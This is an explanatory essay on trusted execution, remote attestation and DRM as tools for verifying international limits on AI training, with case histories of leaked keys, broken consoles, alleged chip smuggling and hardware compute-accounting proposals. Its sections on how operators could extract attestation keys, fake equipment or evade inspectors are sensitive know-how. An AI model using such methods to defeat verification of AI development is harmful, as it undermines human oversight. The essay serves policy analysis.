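# Attestation, DRM and Trusted Execution When the Operator Is the Adversary

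## What each mechanism was built to resist, and what inverting that means

Trusted execution environments (TEEs), remote attestation and digital rights management (DRM) let people rely on a computer that somebody else controls. A film studio uses DRM to let the owner of a television box watch a film but not copy it. A hospital that rents servers from a cloud company can run its software in a TEE, which hides patient records from the company's administrators. The hospital can use remote attestation to check from a distance that the server is running the right software.

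Researchers in AI governance have proposed another use for these mechanisms. If states agreed to limit the training of powerful AI models, somebody would have to check what large data centres compute, and the chips inside could produce signed reports about it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls the two sides the Prover and the Verifier. The Prover, or operator, owns or runs the hardware and has it in its possession. The Verifier wants evidence that the operator's claims about its computing are true. The operator would therefore house and maintain the chips whose reports could incriminate it.

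Whether a defence works depends on its threat model, which states whom the defence should stop, what that party can do, and which attacks are out of scope. For cloud computing, MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from an American research organisation, lists a malicious insider at the cloud provider, a hostile tenant on the same physical machine, and an insider at the customer's own firm. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, lists another tenant, a malicious administrator, anyone with physical access to the server, and the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain. A defence can hold against one of these and fail completely against another. A threat model is inverted when a defence is used against a party whose good conduct the original design relied on.

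### The basic terms

A TEE is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), an industry document from the Confidential Computing Consortium, calls for some assurance that outsiders cannot read or change the data in use, or change the code. The processor reads encrypted data from memory, decrypts it with the workload's own key, computes on it inside the isolated part, and encrypts the result before writing it back. The operating system still decides when the workload runs, but can read only the encrypted contents of its memory. Intel SGX, an older design, isolates a single program. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine (a software imitation of a complete computer), which is then called a confidential virtual machine.

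The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. On an ordinary rented server, it includes the provider's firmware, its operating system and its hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines. A TEE aims to remove these, leaving only the chip, the chip's firmware and the customer's own software. But ANSSI warns that in practice cloud companies often insert their own firmware into a customer's confidential virtual machine.

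A measurement is a hash of the software and settings loaded into a TEE, recorded by the hardware. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two files that give the same number, so the hash can be used to identify the file. Attestation is a report from the hardware that gives the measurement and the kind of chip. The hardware signs the report with a secret key, called the attestation key, which the chip vendor certifies.

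The chain of checks has to end at a root of trust, which is the secret, circuit or certificate authority on which every later guarantee depends. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), which sets out internet engineers' common vocabulary for attestation, uses the term for components that somebody has to vouch for because no evidence about them exists. A verifier can check everything above the root, but it has to accept the root itself on the word of the manufacturer or of whoever has inspected the manufacturer.

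DRM is technology that restricts what the owner of a device can do with content or software on it. It may use a TEE or attestation, but the term refers to this purpose rather than to a particular mechanism.

### One attestation, from start-up to the verifier's check

Intel's server chips are a good example because both their keys and their attestation reports have been described in detail. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), by Intel's own engineers, explains the keys, and *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reports. Each processor leaves the factory with secret values in its fuses, and Intel keeps a copy of one of them. The chip and Intel can both derive the same signing key from that value, and Intel publishes a certificate for the key. Servers with several processors generate a shared secret later,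 in the field, and register it with Intel to the same effect.

1. The machine starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor hashes the memory contents it starts with and stores the hash in a protected register.
2. Further software loads in stages, and each stage hashes the next before handing over control. The registers for these later hashes accept additions only. Each addition replaces the old value by the rule *new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)*, where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". The final value thus depends on every stage and on their order, and a malicious program that loads late cannot erase the record of its own loading.
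3. The verifier sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before. The virtual machine places the number in a field of the report reserved for such data.
4. A small Intel program on the same processor, itself running in a TEE, signs the report with the attestation key. A second Intel program has already certified that key, using the signing key that derives from the chip's fuses.
5. The verifier checks the signature on the report, then the certificate for the attestation key, then Intel's certificate for the chip, and so on up to Intel's root certificate, of which it already holds a copy.
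6. The verifier compares the measurements with a list of known good values, confirms that its own random number appears in the report, and checks that the chip's firmware is not a version with known flaws.

The random number shows that the report is fresh, so an operator cannot reuse an old one. AI workloads add a second round of attestation because most of the computing happens on separate accelerator chips. Nvidia's H100 accelerator has its own identity key and certificate chain. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains how the virtual machine can collect the accelerator's report and bundle it with the processor's.

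A successful check establishes only that a key certified by Intel has signed a statement containing certain hashes. The verifier infers that the key has never left the chip, that the circuits measured the software accurately, and that this software controls everything that runs afterwards. But ANSSI points out that a host can add memory pages after start-up that no measurement covers, so the software measured first must check whatever it loads next.

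The last inference is that the hash belongs to harmless software, which is harder to establish under a treaty than in the cloud. A cloud customer usually wrote or chose the program, so a matching hash is enough. An AI operator writes its own training code, so the verifier may have a hash that exactly identifies a program it doesn't understand. Even with the source code, the verifier has to know that this source produced that hash. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, treats the choice of who compiles the program as a security problem, because if one party builds it alone, the others cannot rule out a hidden function. The guide's first remedy is a reproducible build, in which every party compiles the same source and compares the results.

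### Who relies on whom

The same attestation can serve quite different arrangements of trust.

| Use | Protected party | Distrusted party | Holder of the device | Trusted for physical security | Cost of one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRM | Seller of the content or software | Owner of the device | Owner of the device | Nobody; the device has to protect itself | Unlicensed copies, possibly from every device of that design |
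| Cloud TEEs | Customer whose code and data run on rented machines | The operator's software and administrators, and other customers | Cloud operator | Cloud operator | Exposure of customers' data and harm to the operator's reputation |
| AI verification | Verifier, and those who rely on its findings | The operator as a whole, including its staff and its building | Operator | Nobody, unless the parties agree on inspectors or guards | A forbidden training run that the verifier certifies as absent |

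DRM has treated the device's owner as the adversary from the start. A studio sells to millions of strangers it cannot supervise, so the player has to withstand its owner's attacks for as long as the owner keeps trying. The seller most fears a class break, in which one successful attack defeats every device that has the same design or shares the same secret. Birkholz and colleagues already describe an AI version of this arrangement, in which a manufacturer ships a machine learning model inside its devices and wants to hide it from attackers, possibly including the customer. The manufacturer's server releases the model, or the key to decrypt it, only to a device that passes attestation.

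Cloud TEEs are built for customers who distrust the operator's software but still trust the operator with the physical machine. Johnson and colleagues describe hardware owners who want to host other people's work and tell them that they need not trust the host with their data. Rezabek and colleagues point out that customers still trust the operator to provide physical access to the machine and not to exploit it, and that the attestation report contains nothing about where the machine is. ANSSI notes that chip vendors exclude physical attacks from their security targets, and it advises anyone who fears a targeted attack by the provider to change provider or use their own hardware under physical guard. RAND's glossary entry *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* nevertheless repeats a digital asset firm's claim that such enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access.

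SGX's physical protections changed when it moved from personal computers to servers. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, describes SGX as a design for desktop DRM that cloud companies later adopted. That may be too narrow, since Johnson and colleagues name premium video alongside fingerprint matching, password vaults and blockchain wallets, but SGX did begin on personal computers. The original design encrypted memory and kept a tree of check values so that the chip could detect altered or replayed memory contents. The tree took up storage and slowed large workloads, so Intel replaced it with other checks for multi-processor servers. By the engineers' own comparison, the server version keeps all its protection against hostile software. Against hardware attacks, it no longer protects the integrity of memory or prevents replay, and it preserves secrecy only if the attacker sees the encrypted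 data once and cannot watch it change. This was a reasonable compromise for a machine in a guarded building, owned by a company that could lose customers. But the server chips an AI verifier would encounter therefore have less physical protection, in this respect, than the earlier desktop design.

Finally, AI verification cannot rely, as these mechanisms do, on the operator to guard the building. Rezabek and colleagues propose strengthening cloud attestation by having the data centre vouch for its machines. They argue that the data centre is a disinterested third party, which would lose more in reputation and revenue by attacking its own hardware than it could gain. But an operator under a training limit is an interested party. The attestation standard's own remedy for physical risk is to accept reports only from particular devices, such as those on one's own premises. Birkholz and colleagues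 note that a verifier would not trust devices owned by others as much, and in AI verification every device of interest belongs to someone else.

The consequences of failure also change. The Confidential Computing Consortium states its goal as making an attack by the machine's owner no longer "economically or logically viable", and adds that nation states and some academic institutions may weigh these considerations differently. After a failure, it expects the vendor to patch the flaw, verifiers to stop accepting compromised keys, and later reports to show the new version. That works tolerably well for a bank or a hospital, which loses some data and then regains a safe system. But repairing the chips after a forbidden training run does not remove the finished model, which, as Gloria Z observes, is a collection of numbers that anyone holding it can copy or carry across a border.

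### Three kinds of operator

"The operator" covers parties with very different means and motives, and the same attack can be decisive for one and irrelevant to another.

The mildest adversary is a firm cutting corners. It has customers, licences and employees who may talk, and the gain from some unreported computing may not be worth a scandal. Gloria Z identifies this kind of firm as the adversary that confidential computing is meant to resist. Some work on AI verification assumes an adversary with about the same capabilities. *Training Witnesses* (2026), which presents a scheme for proving how a training run went, assumes a malicious trainer who has full user-level control of the training script, data, memory and storage but cannot break standard hash functions or signatures. Such a trainer works only through software, which is probably the right assumption for a company that would not dare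 to open its servers and attach instruments to them.

A buyer of smuggled chips has no reputation with the verifier to protect. The trade appears to be large, although the cases below are criminal charges, not convictions. US prosecutors accuse the owner of a Californian technology company of sending servers with restricted AI chips to China (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). In Taiwan, prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 over a scheme involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, and called a senior manager at Nvidia its central figure (China Economic Review, *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China*, 2026). A US indictment from March 2026 values the servers involved at no less than $2.5 billion. The accused, who worked with the server maker Super Micro, allegedly used fake equipment to mislead a US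 inspector (Choudhury, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*, 2026).

If the allegations are true, the smugglers worked inside the supply chain and deceived human inspectors without having to defeat a chip's security. The buyer has the hardware for as long as it likes and only needs the chip to work, so it would be content to disable any reporting or licensing function. A government that has signed a treaty, by contrast, must keep producing convincing reports.

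A state is the hardest case. According to Gloria Z, it may have had physical access to data centres in advance, and it has large intelligence services and leverage over hardware vendors. The leverage matters because the vendor is the root of trust, and whoever can certify a chip's key can in principle produce valid reports for a chip that does not exist. ANSSI puts attackers who can coerce suppliers in the same class as the manufacturer, and notes that confidential computing explicitly excludes such attackers, including state-level ones. A cloud customer can accept that exclusion, but it would not work for a treaty between major powers, because the excluded attackers would include the parties to the treaty.

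An adversary's willingness to tamper openly is separate from its ability to do so. CNAS (2024), from the American think tank Center for a New American Security, divides the settings for on-chip controls into minimally, covertly and openly adversarial ones. It cautions that commercial versions of the technology are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. A smuggler's customer may be weaker than a state and still act more openly, because it has already broken the law by having the chip. A state inside a treaty it values is a covert adversary, meaning it will cheat only if it expects not to be caught. Tamper evidence, which leaves traces of interference that an inspector can find, may deter such a state even where nothing prevents the interference, but it does little against a buyer whose machines will never be inspected.

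### What the operator fears from the verifier

Operators also distrust verifiers. An AI company's most valuable property is the weights of its trained models, followed closely by the models' design and training methods. A verifier from a rival state, or a contractor who also serves competitors, would be an obvious route for theft. Even an operator that doesn't intend to cheat therefore has good reason to refuse an inspection that exposes this property.

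Commercial AI services in the cloud already face a version of this problem. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three parties to such a service: the owner of the model, the owner of the data that users submit, and the provider of the machines. The two owners want secrecy without having to trust anyone else, and the provider wants to assure them that it cannot see the model or the data. To meet these aims, the design relies on the provider to guarantee that the hardware's root of trust is sound and that its private key has not leaked. In a treaty, the provider is the operator, so this guarantee would come from the party under inspection.

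Birkholz and colleagues note that an attestation report may contain sensitive information about the system, so the machine producing it may first require the verifier to identify itself, or even to pass an attestation of its own. One side then has to go first, with evidence that is safe to show to a party it has not yet authenticated.

A short report is far from enough to check a training run, because someone may have to repeat part of the run with the real model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers doing this in a data centre that both sides trust, which would confirm that a segment of training gives the declared result and release nothing else. Weights and architectures would have to be highly unlikely to leak, and the paper says mutual confidence in existing chips is difficult to achieve. Its substitutes for that confidence include limiting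 how much information can leave the building and using on-site staff who have little contact with the outside.

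## Copy protection, where the adversary always owned the device

A DVD player has to decrypt a film to show it, so the player must contain a decryption key. But the player belongs to the person the studio wants to stop from copying the film. Engineers can hide the key in a chip or spread it through a program, but they cannot leave it out. *Hardening With Hardware*, a set of Microsoft slides (Weston, 2018), quotes the third of Microsoft's "immutable laws of security": if an attacker has unrestricted physical access to your computer, "it's not your computer anymore".

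The attestation key in an AI chip would be in the same position, because the operator has the chip. DRM engineers have worked with this problem for decades, and their successes and failures are evidence of how long a secret can last inside a device whose owner wants to extract it.

*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft researchers, distinguishes between tying a program to one machine and protecting a film. To tie a program to a machine, its maker only has to stop people from altering the part that checks the machine's identity. To protect a film, the maker also has to hide and manage secrets. The researchers thought the program was easier to protect, although people had broken every software scheme on the market by then. Attestation is more like protecting a film, since it depends on a key that nobody can extract.

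### DVDs, Blu-ray and the revocation of leaked keys

Film studios encrypted DVDs with the Content Scramble System (CSS), and makers of licensed players received keys to decrypt them. In 1999 a program called DeCSS appeared on the internet that could decrypt DVDs without a licensed player. Its writers had taken a key from a software player made by Xing, which had protected the key poorly. The studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the American law against circumventing copy protection. The code spread anyway, and Biddle and colleagues mention copies on websites, in newsgroups and on T-shirts. They call this weakness, a class break, "break once, break everywhere". They still count CSS as a commercial success because DVDs sold far better than the industry had hoped.

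For the next generation of discs, HD DVD and Blu-ray, the industry adopted AACS, a system that could recover from a leak. Each player has a set of device keys, which it uses to obtain the title key that decrypts a particular film. If a player's device keys leak, the studios can make new discs on which those keys no longer work. This is called revocation, or "blacklisting" in *AACS* (2007), a series of posts from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP.

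AACS soon had to revoke keys. Attackers began to crack individual discs around the end of 2006, and the first player key appeared on the internet in February 2007. The attackers had worked on software players for personal computers, and the keys they found could decrypt every disc on sale. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *DVD Security Group Says It Fixed Flaws* (2007), the chairman of the AACS licensing body said in April that it was deactivating the keys of one such player, made by InterVideo. Corel, the player's owner, warned customers that they would be unable to play high-definition discs unless they installed a free update. Stand-alone players were unaffected.

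The first discs to revoke the leaked keys were due in shops on 22 May. On 17 May SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sells copying software, updated its program to copy them. According to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept quiet about it until the licensing body had revoked all the others. The licensing body could work out which player SlySoft had used and revoke that key too. But it was contractually bound to give manufacturers ninety days' notice, and every disc already in the shops could still be copied. Even without the notice period, pressing and shipping new discs would have taken at least several weeks.

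Revocation works only if the licensing body knows which key has leaked, and it protects only future discs. It also cuts off honest users. Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) explains that blacklisting the leaked keys alone would have stopped the affected players from working for law-abiding customers. The companies therefore had to give those customers new software with new keys. They also had to restructure the software, because otherwise the attackers could have found the new keys by repeating their earlier analysis. Restructuring a program takes months, far longer than issuing new keys.

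A separate key for every device would limit the harm to one owner. It would not help much if all devices of a model had the same flaw, because an attacker could buy another one and extract its key by the same method. The authority would then have to choose between revoking each key only after it had been extracted and cutting off every device of that model.

The authority sometimes does better by not revoking a leaked key. Princeton CITP imagines an attacker who keeps a player's device keys secret and publishes only the title keys of a few films each week. If the authority revokes the device keys, the attacker has no more reason to hide them and can publish them, which would let anyone decrypt every older disc that the player could read. If it does nothing, the attacker keeps releasing a few films a week. A shrewd attacker would release just few enough to avoid revocation. A verifier whose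 spies discovered a leaked attestation key would face a related choice, because revoking the key would reveal what the verifier knew.

### Leaks of the maker's own secrets

Revocation depends on the authority keeping its own secrets safe. In 2010, the authority behind another system, HDCP, lost its most important secret, the master key. HDCP protects video on the cable between a player and a television. According to Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, it encrypts the signal and lets each device check that the other is licensed. This check closely resembles attestation, since a device uses a secret key to show that an outside authority has approved it.

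In September 2010 somebody posted the HDCP master key online. TechSpot reported that Intel had confirmed the key was genuine and could be used to generate valid device keys. Anyone with the master key could make a device that other equipment would accept as licensed. Revoking individual device keys would do little to stop them, because they could generate new ones.

Intel responded that several hundred companies held licences and would continue to use the system, and that the DMCA provided a remedy against anyone who sold a circumvention device. The leak did less immediate harm than DeCSS had. Schneier on Security's *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (2010) quotes a report that using the key would require custom hardware, so Hollywood had more to fear from black-market manufacturers than from a program that anyone could download.

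Sony signed approved PlayStation 3 software with a private key that was never in the console. Each console held only the public key needed to check the signatures. In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow showed at a hacker conference in Berlin that Sony had made a mistake in producing its signatures, which let anyone calculate the private key from signed software already released. Sony issued new firmware and in January 2011 sued several people, including George Hotz, who had published a key. It settled with Hotz that April.

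A verifier that relies on a chip vendor's certificates could receive false reports if the vendor lost a master key or used a signing key carelessly, even if no secrets leaked from the hardware in the operator's building.

### The console that lasted twelve years

The best evidence that a device can resist its owner is Microsoft's Xbox One, which went on sale in November 2013. Console makers often sell the machine at a loss and earn the money back on games, so piracy threatens the whole business. In the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019), Microsoft security engineer Chen claims that people had modified every earlier console since the first Atari to play pirated games, and that the Xbox One and PlayStation 4 had ended the pattern. The claim about the PlayStation 4 is doubtful, since Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release* counts it as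 jailbroken by 2016.

Microsoft designed the Xbox One on the assumption that its owner was the attacker. *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), by the firmware company 3mdeb, recounts a talk by Chen on the design. The designers trusted only the main processor chip, because its circuits were too small for a customer to alter at a reasonable cost. They assumed that the owner could interfere with every connection to the chip and with all data arriving from the disc, the hard drive or memory. They aimed to make modifying a console cost more than ten games, or about $600. The threat model excluded attacks that needed a semiconductor manufacturer's laboratory tools.

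Microsoft also designed the console to limit the damage if part of its security failed. Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), an abstract of the talk that announced the break, describes separate protection for each layer of software and keys that changed between versions, so breaking one version did not let an attacker decrypt the next. But Microsoft could never replace the boot ROM, a small program built permanently into the chip that runs first and checks everything that loads after it. Microsoft therefore gave it extra defences against physical interference.

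At the RE//verse conference in 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed that he could defeat those defences by disturbing the chip's power supply during start-up, which gave him control of the boot ROM and everything that depends on it. *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier on Security, 2026) relays his conclusion that the console is completely compromised, including the encryption of its games and firmware, and that Microsoft cannot patch the flaw. The failed assumption was that a carefully hardened program could withstand any physical fault a console owner could cause.

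The break is harder to use than DeCSS was. According to Pure Xbox (2026), it works only on the 2013 model, and the owner has to make several difficult hardware changes to each console. The later Xbox One S and X have so far remained unbroken. Weston's slides list protection against such faults among the features of the Xbox One X, so Microsoft had strengthened at least one later model years before anyone publicly broke the original. TechSpot mentions speculation that the attack could become easier if developers build an add-on chip to automate it.

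Twelve years probably overstates the strength of the design. From 2016 Microsoft let people pay for a developer mode in which they could run their own programs and emulators, and Kotaku passes on the suggestion that this removed the main reason for hacking the console. 3mdeb also reports that Chen described a group that bought several consoles, took the chips apart layer by layer and broke the protections. If that account is right, people with laboratory tools had beaten the design by 2019, while the public still thought it unhackable. That would matter a lot for AI verification, because the most capable operators have such tools and no wish to publish their results.

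### The darknet argument, and the reply that delay is enough

These cases fit a general argument against DRM that Biddle and colleagues made in 2002, before most of the cases happened. They use "darknet" to mean all the ways people share copies, from file-sharing networks to discs passed between friends. The argument has three premises.

1. *Any widely distributed work will reach some users in a form that they can copy.* Some fraction of users, possibly experts, will overcome the protection, or somebody will obtain the work before the seller has applied it. The premise requires only one success among millions of customers. It gives no date for that success, which leaves room for a system like the Xbox One.
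2. *Users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.* This depends on the alternatives. The researchers observe that few people in 2002 would struggle to download a film that they could rent for a few dollars, and that companies mostly obey the law and police their own networks.
3. *Fast connections link the users.* Most people still had slow modems in 2002, but the researchers expected broadband to spread. They also expected sharing to survive legal attack. Courts could close a central service such as Napster, but would have much more trouble with small groups of friends.

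If all three premises hold, copies from the weakest device supply everybody else, and the strength of the other devices hardly matters. The researchers conclude that even sophisticated DRM is ineffective when the darknet is perfectly efficient, but that even weak DRM works very well when users are in small, isolated groups. They add that strong DRM can reduce sales, because a paid copy with restrictions is worth less to the customer than a free copy without them.

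Defenders of DRM can accept much of this and reply that a studio needs only to delay copying. Most films earn their money early, so a system that lasts a few months may have done its job. A later post in Princeton CITP's *AACS* series turns this reply into a mathematical model. It supposes that the value of protecting a disc is highest on the day of release and then declines exponentially, with a time constant *L*. Attackers break a new player every *C* days on average, and a break is equally likely on any day. The authority revokes each broken player once the attackers have used it, while the attackers choose when to use it. If both sides play as well as they can, the studios keep approximately this share of the value of protection:

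*share kept = C / (C + L)*

A simpler case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose a disc loses all protection at the first break after its release. The share of its value still to come after *t* days is *e^(−t/L)*. If the waiting time for a break is random with an average of *C*, the average share still to come at the break is *L/(C + L)*, and the studio has already earned the rest. With breaks every three weeks and a commercial life *L* of thirteen weeks, the studio keeps about 19 percent of the value. With one break a year, it keeps 80 percent.

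Princeton CITP guessed that *C* would be weeks for AACS and *L* would be months, which would be bad for the studios. The Xbox One was the opposite case, because Gaasedelen's break came after newer consoles had largely replaced it. Judged by how long it delayed a break, Microsoft had almost entirely succeeded.

Delaying key extraction has a different value for a verifier than for a film studio. An attestation key needs to stay secret only while the verifier accepts new reports signed with it. If it leaks later, nobody can use it to alter reports the verifier already holds, whereas a film can be copied for as long as anyone wants it. But the chips may be in use for years, and a hidden training run does not lose importance as quickly as a newly released film. The verifier also may not learn that a key has been extracted. AACS could react to stolen keys because people published them or sold software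 that used them, but a state that had extracted an attestation key would do neither.

### When Intel dropped the enclave

A secure system can also fail its users when its vendor drops it. Ultra HD Blu-ray, the disc format for 4K films, required Intel SGX for playback on a Windows computer, so its DRM relied directly on a TEE. gHacks' *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (2022) also lists newer versions of HDCP and AACS as requirements.

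Intel then dropped SGX from its consumer chips, starting with the eleventh generation of Core processors. Intel confirms on a support page that computers with those chips or later ones cannot play the discs. CyberLink, which makes the PowerDVD player, says in *Why can’t I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies on my new Intel CPU* that supporting the format on newer processors and the latest Windows systems is no longer feasible. It advises customers to keep their seventh- to tenth-generation chips, and to check that any update to Windows or Intel's drivers still supports SGX before installing it.

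Customers lost playback because the studios' rules depended on a feature that Intel was free to discontinue, though neither the discs nor the customers' rights to watch them had changed. A training agreement that named one vendor's attestation system would carry the same risk, with larger consequences. If the vendor dropped the system from its next chips, the parties would have to do without those chips, accept them without attestation reports or renegotiate the technical rules. Older chips could lose support too, as CyberLink's warning about updates shows.

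### How far the comparison with AI verification goes

In both DRM and AI verification, the adversary possesses the device. A console owner can work on the machine in private, make mistakes, buy another and try again, and an AI operator can do the same with its chips. Rohlf (2024) calls proposals to build export controls into AI chips conceptually very similar to DRM. He expects a state to obtain large numbers of the devices, which would let it overcome most physical defences, and also to go after the source code and the engineers who write it.

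In both settings the defender's position weakens over time, because the secret in a chip has to stay hidden for the life of the chip while attackers' methods improve every year. Biddle and colleagues made this objection to proposals for building copy detectors into computers and sound cards. They predicted that the detectors would be useless within days of going on sale, although customers would expect to keep the hardware for years. Software updates can partly offset this, but Rohlf points out that patching is harder when an adversary has the device.

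The studios had some leverage over updates, because a customer who refused the AACS update could not watch new films. A verifier can reject reports from outdated firmware, which gives it similar leverage over an operator that wants to remain in good standing under a treaty, but none over a buyer of smuggled chips.

Class breaks, in which one attack works on every device, threaten both uses. Rohlf contrasts a software flaw present in every chip, which an attacker can exploit cheaply and repeatedly, with a design that forces the attacker to extract a different key from each chip with special hardware. He argues that an attacker should at best face a cost that grows in proportion to the number of chips. CSS and HDCP would fail that test badly. The original Xbox One comes closer, since Gaasedelen's attack requires work on every console. But its designers assumed a customer who would not spend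 $600 to avoid paying for games, and an AI operator could justify spending far more.

The comparison overstates the damage from a single break. Once one copy of a film leaks, everyone else can copy it, but compromising one AI chip does far less damage because a large training run needs thousands of chips working together. An operator that had to tamper with each chip separately would need far more time, staff and secrecy than a film pirate. This is a good reason not to apply the darknet argument directly to AI chips. Biddle and colleagues themselves limit it to works sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous customers, and exclude military and industrial secrets. But if a stolen key or a shared flaw works on every chip, the verifier is no better off than the studios were with DVDs.

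Anti-circumvention law helps a verifier much less than it helped the studios. Intel could treat the leaked HDCP key as a manageable problem partly because an electronics company that used it could expect a lawsuit. Similar laws would deter an AI company with offices, customers and executives in a country that enforced them, but not a state, which can authorise its own engineers to break the chips. Even SlySoft, a private business, kept selling its software from Antigua while the DMCA prohibited such tools in the United States.

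Inspection is the verifier's main advantage. Microsoft cannot enter millions of living rooms to look for altered consoles, although the changes to an Xbox One's circuit board would be easy to see. Large data centres are few enough to visit, and a treaty could give inspectors the right to open machines chosen at random. The chance of such a visit may matter more to a covert adversary than the strength of the chip's protections. Inspectors would still need to know where the machines were and whether they were looking at the real ones, since the smugglers allegedly used fake equipment.

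DRM can also deter copying without preventing it. In a technique called fingerprinting, a seller hides a mark identifying the buyer in each copy, so that the seller can trace the source if the copy appears on a file-sharing network. Biddle and colleagues doubted that courts would accept such marks as proof, and warned that buyers could damage them by combining several copies. But they noted that a buyer who tried to remove a mark could not be sure it was gone, because the seller could keep the fingerprinting method secret. The same uncertainty would make tampering riskier for an operator that did not know exactly what an inspector would examine.

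## What proposals for checking training runs ask of the hardware

Copy protection usually has to establish only that a device has a licence. Checking a training run involves many more facts. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, lists several that a rule could depend on:

- the total compute, meaning the number of arithmetic steps in the run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP);
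- the training data, for example whether it contains code for cyberattacks;
- the settings, such as how much of the run used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error);
- the finished model's scores on tests of its abilities.

The verifier also needs to know whether the operator left any runs undeclared, so the operator has to account for all its chips' time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier checks the entries. The unexplained chip-hours must be too few to complete a forbidden run.

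Current laws rely on the compute figures that developers report. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. But Ansari (2026) surveys 20 mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and finds that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check reported compute.

Hardware could supply some of the missing evidence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers. It describes four mechanisms: reports about workloads, reports about which accelerators are connected, location checks, and licences that a chip needs to run. The proposals below range from software for existing chips to changes throughout the chip's circuits.

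### Attestation with chips already on sale

Processors and accelerators with TEEs can already sign attestation reports, so a scheme that relies on them needs little new hardware. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, of a three-part report on hardware guarantees, describe the approach of a company called EQTY Lab:

1. The processor and accelerator use their hardware keys to sign a record of the software first loaded on them.
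2. A temporary key for the session signs any code or data that loads later.
3. The operator gives an auditor detailed logs, which the auditor checks against the signatures.

A more advanced version would run the auditor's checks as a program in the TEE. The program would sign a certificate if the workload passed, and the operator would not have to reveal its model.

This scheme assumes that the operator will not extract the keys or interfere with the chips, and will run all the relevant work in the TEE. Petrie and Aarne point out that a TEE makes records harder to falsify but does not stop a developer from running other software outside it. They judge the approach probably insecure against sophisticated actors with unrestricted physical access, though perhaps good enough for domestic regulation. For use between states, they see it as a stopgap that would need support from tamper evidence,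 intelligence agencies and additional sensors.

Scale is another difficulty. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 Nvidia H100s, which are graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common type of AI accelerator. Nvidia's documents show that by April 2026 confidential computing on its GPUs already supported workloads that use several GPUs. Ansari wrote that month that it did not, citing an earlier report by Petrie and others.

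*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a mode for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, that assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one confidential virtual machine. The mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs, but not traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. The newer Blackwell generation also supports eight GPUs and encrypts NVLink traffic.

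Blackwell's NVLink encryption reached customers later than the hardware. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, someone promised the feature in a coming release, and a user later confirmed that it worked on eight GPUs. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* now lists support for up to eight GPUs on the B200 and B300 systems. In Nvidia's container system, every GPU on a host has to belong to the same confidential virtual machine, according to *Supported Platforms*.

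In late 2026, customers can attest eight GPUs together, and Nvidia is extending the limit to a rack of 72. It advertises confidential computing across all the GPUs in its Vera Rubin NVL72, and GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* names several cloud providers adopting the platform. A run the size of Llama 3's would still need 2,000 eight-GPU servers or more than 200 racks, and the verifier would need further evidence that the separate reports came from the same run. Ansari's broader conclusion, that TEEs suit limited tasks better than whole frontier training runs, still holds.

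Nvidia's design choices also reflect its cloud customers' needs. Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, but a training run can last for months. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that full confidential mode disables the chip's performance counters because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing. Those counters record operations, and Ansari discusses a proposal to adapt them to measure compute. The mode Nvidia recommends for AI labs on dedicated machines treats the lab's own administrators as trusted, but in AI verification those administrators would work for the operator.

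### Shavit's snapshots and training transcripts

Shavit's scheme predates the other proposals here and influenced several of them. It needs firmware that can pause the chip, read its memory and store a record. It also needs hardware that runs only firmware signed by the chipmaker.

1. At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes the chip and saves a copy of the model weights in its memory. If the operator knew when this would happen, it could replace the weights with false ones.
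2. The firmware hashes the copy. It stores the hash where only the firmware can write, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
3. For every run, the operator keeps a training transcript, which consists of the settings, the data in the order of use, and copies of the weights from different stages. The verifier receives hashes of the transcript.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register of owners. They check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for tampering.
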